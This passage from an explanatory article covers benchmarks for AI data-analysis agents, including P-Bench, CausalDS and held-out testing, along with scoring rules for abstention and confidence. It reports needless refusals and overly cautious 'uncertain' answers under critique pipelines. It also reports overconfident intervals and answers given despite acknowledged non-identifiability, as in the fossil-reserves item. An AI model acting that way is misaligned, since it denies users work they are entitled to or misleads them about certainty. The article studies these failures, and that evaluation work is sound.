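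That task is an example of the problem that P-Bench, the paper's benchmark, is meant to measure. P-Bench has 425 questions about real data from economics, biology and medicine. For each one, the agent has to choose a test, run it, and report a p-value and a conclusion. The answer key comes from rerunning a reference analysis, such as the one in the published study, and experts reviewed every task. The "raw" score below is the share of correct conclusions at the 5% level. The "strict" score also requires a p-value close to the reference. If the reference is 0.02, values from about 0.005 to 0.05 count as close.

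| Model | Easy, raw | Easy, strict | Hard, raw | Hard, strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 92.9% | 64.7% | 58.3% | 30.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70.9% | 54.2% | 46.8% | 26.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 78.5% | 41.4% | 51.5% | 23.7% |
| Fisher-R1 14B | 87.4% | 64.2% | 65.8% | 33.0% |

GPT-5.4's raw score of 58.3% on the hard questions is poor, since tossing a coin would score 50%. These scores are not false-discovery rates, because a wrong conclusion may be either a missed effect or a false one. The answer key also depends on the reference analysts' judgement, and on a hard question another defensible test might give a different p-value. If effects were planted, the dataset's author would at least know whether an effect existed.

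Fisher-R1 is a version of the Qwen model that Miao and colleagues trained on 8,642 synthetic tasks, some with no planted effect and the rest with a borderline or medium one. The answer key for each task is the result of running the appropriate test on the finished dataset, so it measures the quality of the analysis rather than the truth of the conclusion. Out of 1,000 datasets with no effect, about 50 will have a p-value below 0.05 by chance, and for those the correct answer under this key is "significant". A grader that used the planted truth would mark the same answer as a false finding. Miao and colleagues' choice is sensible for training, since a careful analyst with the same data would also have reported a significant result, and penalizing that would train the model to discount the results of sound tests.

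The training also improved results on real data. In one run through all 425 P-Bench questions, the strict score of the smaller, 7-billion-parameter version rose from 29% to 50%. It was still weak on data to which Miao and colleagues had added faults such as outliers, where its strict score was 23%, compared with 57% on clean data.

In P-Bench, agents evaluate one hypothesis at a time, and the benchmark does not test whether they correct for multiple comparisons. An agent with a perfect score could still report all 88 false pairs in the earlier example.

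### Held-out tests and enforced correction

One remedy for chance patterns is to retest each claim on rows the agent has not used. Suppose the agent splits the rows of the table with 1,770 pairs in half and reports only interactions that are significant in the same direction in both halves. False findings drop from 88 to about 2. But tests on each half have less power than tests on the whole table, so the agent finds only 5 of the 20 real interactions instead of 16. With four times as many rows, it would find 19.

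DiscoPER uses a split of this kind. On the original wildlife records, 72.7% of its proposals passed, compared with 62.2% and 56.6% for two rival systems. This pass rate is not precision. Zhao and colleagues point out that a system can raise it by proposing obvious hypotheses. The rate fell in longer runs as DiscoPER used up the easy ones.

Held-out rows become a weaker test with repeated use. If an agent learns which claims passed and proposes new ones accordingly, it gradually fits its search to those rows. DiscoPER runs some of this risk because its review step uses earlier verdicts to guide later proposals. Sargsyan (2025), in *Structural Enforcement of Statistical Rigor in AI-Driven Discovery*, avoids this by giving every hypothesis its own set of held-out rows. In a small table, this makes small effects much harder to detect. Ten hypotheses sharing 1,000 rows would get 100 each, and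 the smallest effect that a comparison of two equal groups could reliably detect would rise from 0.18 to 0.56 standard deviations.

Sargsyan's system also forces the agent to correct for multiple testing. The Benjamini–Hochberg method needs all the p-values at once, but an agent proposes hypotheses one by one, without knowing how many there will be. Sargsyan therefore uses an existing procedure called LORD, which adjusts the significance threshold based on earlier results. The threshold becomes stricter over a run of failures and looser after a discovery. In one illustration, the second hypothesis has a p-value of 0.048 and fails because the threshold is about 0.0025. The program won't run a test without updating LORD's record of earlier results, so the agent can't skip the correction.

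In a simulation with 2,000 hypotheses, of which 10% were true, the usual 5% significance level led to a false discovery rate of 41%. LORD reduced the rate to 1.1%, which was stricter than the 5% target required, but power fell from 64% to 29%. The agent therefore loses about 70 of the 128 real effects it would have found, and removes about 90 false ones. This may not be worthwhile for a shop chain that can try out each suggestion at little cost, but it looks better for a hospital that would change its treatment based on the report.

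Correction works only if the p-values are valid. In one of Sargsyan's case studies, a test compared five attempts to improve a classifier on overlapping portions of the data and treated the 30 results as independent. Three of the attempts got p-values below 0.0001 and passed even LORD's thresholds. A valid test on separate held-out rows gave p-values between 0.125 and 1 for all five. With a larger dataset that provided about 720 held-out rows per hypothesis, the valid test found all three real improvements and rejected the two changes that did nothing.

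A decoy such as the specialist visit passes all these safeguards because its correlation with the outcome is not due to chance. The agent still has to adjust for severity to remove the correlation.

Adjustment can also remove real effects. If a discount raises sales by bringing in more visitors, the number of visitors may well be one of the 12 columns HypAgent adjusts for. Adjusting for it would remove the part of the discount's effect that works through visitors, and HypAgent could then reject a true claim. OpenHypBench has 49 planted effects that work through an intermediate variable like this, so stricter adjustment could raise an agent's precision on decoys but lower its recall on these effects.

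## Scoring confidence and abstention

An agent that reports nothing makes no false findings, so a benchmark that penalises only wrong answers rewards abstaining. It is often hard to tell with real data whether an agent was right to abstain, but whoever plants the effects in a synthetic dataset knows which questions it can answer, and can count needless abstentions as well as wrong answers.

### Three reasons to withhold a finding

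An agent may have too few rows, there may be no effect, or the quantity may not be identifiable. The shop and hospital examples cover all three cases.

| Question | What the agent sees | Right conclusion | What would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do loyalty cards raise sales? (40 shops) | +2 sales, 95% interval −1.1 to 5.1 | Too few rows to tell | More shops |
| Do loyalty cards raise sales? (1,000 shops) | +0.1 sales, 95% interval −0.5 to 0.7 | Any effect is small | Nothing, the question is settled |
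| Does the drug shorten stays? (severity withheld) | +0.8 days after adjusting for specialist visits | Not identifiable | The severity column, or an experiment |

Calling all three "inconclusive" would hide these differences. With 1,000 shops, "any effect is small" is a finding that could lead a chain to stop paying for the cards. In the hospital, more rows would make the result more misleading, because the interval would narrow around +0.8 when the true effect is −2.

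In a simple SleuthBench item about small samples, Jia and colleagues ask whether there is enough statistical evidence to make claims about a very rare group. If the group had 10 of the 1,000 rows, the 95% interval for its difference from the rest would extend about 0.6 standard deviations on each side of the estimate, which is too wide to rule out a fairly large effect in either direction.

An author could catch agents that always answer "not enough evidence" by adding a matching item in which the group has 300 rows and a planted effect, and giving credit only to agents that get both items right.

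### Points for answering, erring and abstaining

The simplest scoring rule gives 1 point for a right answer, takes away *c* points for a wrong one and gives 0 for abstaining. If the agent's chance of being right is *p*, answering earns *p* − *c*(1 − *p*) on average. That is above zero only when

*p* > *c*/(1 + *c*)

| Penalty *c* | Answer only if the chance of being right exceeds | Average score for answering when 60% sure |
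|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | +0.6 |
| 0.25 | 20% | +0.5 |
| 1 | 50% | +0.2 |
| 3 | 75% | −0.6 |
| 9 | 90% | −3.0 |

With no penalty for wrong answers, an agent should always guess. The author can set the penalty, *c*, to match the harm from acting on a false finding. A shop chain that can cheaply test a suggestion might set it at 0.25, and a hospital might set it at 9. The agent has to know *c* in advance, or its caution will depend on how it guesses it will be scored.

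### Probabilities and ranges

An agent can also state how sure it is. The Brier score is the squared difference between the probability an agent gives a claim and the outcome, which is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. Lower scores are better. An agent that gives a claim a probability of 0.8 scores 0.04 if the claim is true and 0.64 if it is false.

Exaggeration doesn't pay under this rule. If claims of a certain kind are true a share *q* of the time and the agent always gives them probability *p*, its average score is

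*q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)²

If a claim has probability *q* = 0.7 of being true, the agent's expected Brier score, where lower is better, is 0.21 if it reports 0.7, 0.25 if it reports 0.9 and 0.30 if it reports 1. A scoring rule is called proper if an agent gets the best average score by reporting its true confidence.

CausalDS, which generates stories and tables from hidden causal models, uses the Brier score when agents predict a yes/no outcome. Leban and colleagues tested each problem with four different stories. On one prediction problem, Qwen 3.6 35B ranked the cases about equally well with every story, but its Brier score was worse with one story (0.128) than with the other three (about 0.05). That story changed how confident the predictions were, which a score based only on ranking would not have shown.

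The interval score for a range is its width plus a penalty if the range misses the true value. For a 95% interval, the penalty is 40 times the distance from the true value to the nearer end. Suppose three agents estimate the drug's effect with the severity column available, so the correct answer is −2 days.

| 95% interval | Width | Penalty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2.6 to −1.2 | 1.4 | 0 | 1.4 |
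| −1.8 to −1.4 | 0.4 | 40 × 0.2 = 8 | 8.4 |
| −10 to 6 | 16 | 0 | 16 |

The factor of 40 makes an honest 95% interval the best choice. Moving one end outwards by a small amount adds that amount to the width, but reduces the penalty by 40 times as much whenever the true value lies beyond that end. Widening improves the expected score as long as the chance of the true value lying there is above 1 in 40, or 2.5%, so the best interval leaves a 2.5% chance on each side.

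### How CausalDS grades an abstention

In CausalDS, an abstention by either side turns an item into a pass or a fail.

| | Agent answers | Agent abstains |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity is identifiable | Grader scores the answer | Fail |
| Quantity is not identifiable | Fail | Pass |

The pass rate combines these items with questions that have a discrete answer, such as the direction of an effect. Numerical answers go into a separate error score, so a needless refusal removes an item from that score and counts as a fail in the pass rate. Leban and colleagues also publish a total that weights each part by its number of items.

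The total score, where lower is better, penalizes needless refusals too lightly. For effects, Leban and colleagues divide each interval score by 1 plus the size of the true effect and cap the result at 10. On the 100-task exam, one interval can add up to 0.10 to the total, while a needless refusal adds only 0.01. To get the best total, an agent should refuse whenever it expects an interval score above 1. On the hard exam, every model averaged above 1 and would have improved its total by refusing all the answerable interval questions. Its pass rate would have collapsed, which is a good reason to read the two figures together.

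CausalDS also makes some allowance for effects too small to detect. When a question asks for the direction of an effect, the grader accepts either 0 or the true direction if the effect is below 3 × (standard deviation of the outcome)/√(number of rows). For 1,000 shops and a standard deviation of 5, this threshold is 0.47 sales a day. The allowance covers fewer undetectable effects than a factor of 3 might seem to cover, because a difference between two equal groups has twice the standard error of an overall average. An effect of 0.5 is above the threshold but would reach significance only about 35% of the time, so an agent that reported 0 for every non-significant result would usually get that question wrong.

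### Pass rates on the two exams

Leban and colleagues ran twelve models three times on each exam. The realistic exam has 100 items, 16 of them non-identifiable, and the hard exam has 200, 56 of them non-identifiable. The abstention columns below show the share of non-identifiable items on which the model abstained, and the last column counts needless refusals on the hard exam's 144 identifiable items.

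| Model | Pass rate, realistic | Pass rate, hard | Abstained when it should, realistic | Abstained when it should, hard | Needless refusals per run, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.1% | 90.4% | 96% | 100% | Under 1 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68.6% | 85.4% | 52% | 85% | 1 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 73.5% | 83.9% | 50% | 90% | 5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 76.8% | 78.5% | 56% | 80% | 5 |
| GLM 5.3 | 72.8% | 73.0% | 46% | 76% | 7 |
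| K2-MoVA 36B | 72.1% | 71.7% | 54% | 76% | 11 |
| GPT-5.5 | 81.0% | 69.0% | 77% | 88% | 11 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 81.4% | 65.2% | 60% | 65% | 8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 78.7% | 64.5% | 60% | 50% | 2 |
| Kimi K3 | 66.7% | 64.0% | 35% | 51% | 2 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 66.5% | 57.6% | 44% | 58% | 13 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 59.2% | 47.4% | 31% | 44% | 14 |

Models that did well on answerable questions often failed to abstain on non-identifiable ones. On the realistic exam, seven models besides GPT-6 Astra got at least 96% of the answerable discrete questions right but abstained on only 35 to 60% of the non-identifiable items. Claude Opus 4.8 got all the answerable discrete questions right in all three runs, yet still answered 40% of the non-identifiable items. The exam has only 16 non-identifiable items, so differences of a few points between models' abstention rates mean little.

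Across both exams, the models answered about 31% of the non-identifiable items and refused about 3% of the identifiable ones. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had similar pass rates on the hard exam, but GPT-5.5 refused more often, both correctly and incorrectly. The better choice for a user depends on how much harm a wrong answer would do, as with *c*.

### Instruments and front doors

Of the 796 unwarranted answers, 745 came from graphs with an instrument or something resembling one, like the subsidy in the irrigation scene. Ten of the twelve models correctly abstained on more than 92% of the hard-exam items whose graph had a hidden confounder and two observed consequences of it. The models evidently detect hidden confounding but often treat an instrument as enough to estimate the effect anyway.

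Some agents give an estimate even after noting a problem with identification. On one item about fossil reserves, Claude Opus 4.8 wrote that the effect was not identifiable without further assumptions. It then computed an answer from an instrument that explained 0.6% of the variation in the treatment, and justified this by assuming that the effect was the same everywhere.

CausalDS can be criticized for giving no credit to other defensible responses. An agent that reported upper and lower bounds for a non-identifiable effect would fail, although bounds can be more useful than a refusal. For questions about identification, the prompt does tell the agent not to assume a particular equation or a uniform effect. Leban and colleagues acknowledge that CausalDS partly tests whether an agent adopts the benchmark's standard.

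Needless refusals mostly have a different cause, which is a hidden confounder that seems to rule out an answer when the effect can still be estimated. Suppose a discount raises sales only by bringing in visitors, and an unrecorded quality of the shop affects both its discount and its sales but not its visitors directly. The agent can estimate the discount's effect in two steps, a method called front-door identification. If the discount brings in 20 more visitors a day, and each extra visitor adds 0.15 sales among shops with the same discount, then the discount adds 20 × 0.15 = 3 sales a day. On the hard exam's 30 items with this structure, the average pass rate was 41%, and individual models ranged from 87% for GPT-6 Astra to 4% for Gemma 4 26B.

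Leban and colleagues also read the transcripts of eight leading models to find where such errors began. In 61% of the wrong discrete answers, the model's first stated plan already contained the mistake. More analysis rarely helped after that. On the hard exam, models used a median of 116,000 tokens when they gave an unwarranted answer, compared with 26,000 when they correctly abstained.

### Intervals that are too narrow

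About 95% of the agents' 95% intervals should have contained the true effect. Of 2,231 intervals for causal effects on the two exams, 39% did. Coverage fell from 79% on clean data to 29% on the noisiest data. If the errors follow a normal distribution, 39% coverage means the intervals were about a quarter of the width needed for 95% coverage.

Leban and colleagues classify 72% of the misses as intervals in the right place but too narrow, and another 27% as intervals in the wrong place. Half of the narrow intervals would have contained the true effect if they had been 2.7 times as wide.

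But their test for "the right place" is lenient for small effects. It divides the error by 1 plus the size of the true effect and accepts anything up to 0.25. In one scene the true effect was −0.121, and Claude Fable 5.1 estimated −0.017 with an interval from −0.048 to 0.013. The estimate missed 86% of the effect, but its scaled error is only 0.104/1.121, or 0.09, so it counts as acceptable. Fable described the effect as "essentially null", which confuses a failure to measure an effect with evidence that there is none. All eight leading models missed the true value in that scene in every run. The intervals are certainly too narrow, but the 72% figure may overstate how many are centred correctly.

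One likely cause is that agents treat reconstructed variables as if they had observed them. In the hospital example with 40 calibration rows, the agent uses specialist visits to estimate how many patients on the drug are severely ill. If the calibration rows show visits for 70% of severe patients instead of 80%, which is about one standard error off, the agent will conclude that 90% of patients on the drug are severely ill instead of 75%. To capture this uncertainty, the agent has to resample the calibration rows as well as the 1,000 rows of the main table, because resampling only the main table uses the same faulty 70% figure every time.

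Interval errors also explain why GPT-6 Astra, the best model at abstaining, did not win the hard exam. Its intervals contained the true effect 46% of the time across both exams. GLM 5.3, which won, had intervals that contained the true effect most often.

### Ten attempts at the same task

Leban and colleagues gave three models ten attempts at each of 45 tasks. They used the results to calculate the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds and the chance that all *k* do. If a model passes a task in six of its ten attempts, three attempts drawn at random will include a success 97% of the time, but all three will succeed only 17% of the time.

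GPT-6 Astra's rate of passing a task at least once stayed close to its rate of passing on every attempt, and both stayed nearly flat as the number of attempts grew, so it either passed a task almost every time or hardly ever did. For GLM 5.3 and Qwen 3.6 35B, the two rates were far apart by five attempts. Both models came close to Astra's rate of at least one success, but their chance of succeeding on every attempt kept falling. Numerical estimates varied similarly, with all three models making very small errors on their best attempt and errors about ten times as large on their worst. Astra's intervals were its least stable answers.

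Abstention varied a lot between runs. The realistic exam has five non-identifiable items that ask directly about identification. Over three runs, Qwen abstained at least once on each of the five, but every time on only one. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash abstained at least once on four, but on none of them every time.

A user could therefore run an agent several times and treat a mix of answers and refusals as a warning. This would catch some unwarranted answers but not all, since Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a number in all three runs on the fossil-reserves item.

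### When checking leads to "uncertain"

Another remedy is to have other agents criticise each claim and try to refute it. *Propose, Critique, Falsify*, a benchmark presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, tested this with five models on biomedical claims, synthetic statistical experiments and judgements of scientific novelty. The added checking made the systems miss many more true claims, because they answered "uncertain" instead of risking a mistake.

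The false discovery rate is undefined when a system accepts no claims, which happened in many conditions. A hypothetical set of 100 claims, 40 of them true, shows why this rate is a poor measure of how cautious a system is.

| System | Accepts | Of which false | False discovery rate | True claims missed | Score with *c* = 0.5 | Score with *c* = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | 50 | 20 | 40% | 10 | 20 | −30 |
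| Cautious | 4 | 0 | 0% | 36 | 4 | 4 |
| Silent | 0 | 0 | Undefined | 40 | 0 | 0 |

The cautious system has a false discovery rate of zero but misses 90% of the true claims. It is the better choice only when false claims do serious harm.

With checking, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o became too conservative, but GPT-5.4 accepted nearly every claim and had a false discovery rate of 0.75. That figure depends heavily on the mix of claims in the test, because a system that accepts nearly everything has a false discovery rate close to the share of claims that are false. Repeatedly asking a model to refine its own work raised the false discovery rate for every model tested.

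*Propose, Critique, Falsify* concludes that pipeline design alone can't remove these biases. An author who adds a checking step should therefore measure missed claims and false claims separately for each model.

### The share of unanswerable questions

A pass rate also depends on how many questions have no answer. Suppose a bold agent abstains on 50% of unanswerable questions and 3% of answerable ones, while a cautious agent abstains on 95% and 20%. When either agent answers an answerable question, it is right 95% of the time.

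| Unanswerable share | Bold agent | Cautious agent |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 90% | 77% |
| 16% | 85% | 79% |
| 28% | 80% | 81% |
| 50% | 71% | 86% |

The ranking of the two agents reverses at a share of about 26%, which is between the shares on the two CausalDS exams (16% and 28%). The ranking can therefore change even when the agents don't, so a benchmark should publish the two error rates separately and let users weight them by the share they expect in their own work.

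The models gave unwarranted answers to about 42% of the non-identifiable items on the realistic exam and 27% on the hard one. The difference must come from the questions themselves, which differ in type and structure between the exams. The larger number of unanswerable questions on the hard exam can't have made the models more careful. Leban and colleagues start a new conversation for every task, so the models have no information about how common such questions are.

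Telling agents what share of questions are unanswerable could change their behaviour. Suppose an agent notices a feature of a question that is twice as common in unanswerable questions as in answerable ones. If it knows that 16% of questions are unanswerable, the chance that this one is rises to 28%. If it knows the share is 50%, the chance rises to 67%. When a correct abstention scores the same as a correct answer, a capable agent should answer in the first case and abstain in the second, although the question and data are the same.

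The graph determines whether an effect is identifiable, so an agent that has analyzed it correctly has no reason to change its answer when told that unidentifiable effects are rare. When a dataset has too few rows to show whether an effect is real, however, the share of real effects among similar questions is legitimate evidence, and a good statistician would use it.

CausalDS prompts include instructions for abstaining, such as returning an empty value when an average effect is not identifiable. A manager who asks what drives sales seldom adds such an instruction, so agents may abstain less often in ordinary use. A benchmark author could measure this by giving agents the same items under four prompts: one that doesn't mention abstention, one that only offers the option, one that also states the true share of items that call for abstention, and one that states a false share. If an agent's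 answers about identifiability changed with the stated share, the agent would be relying on that figure instead of the graph.
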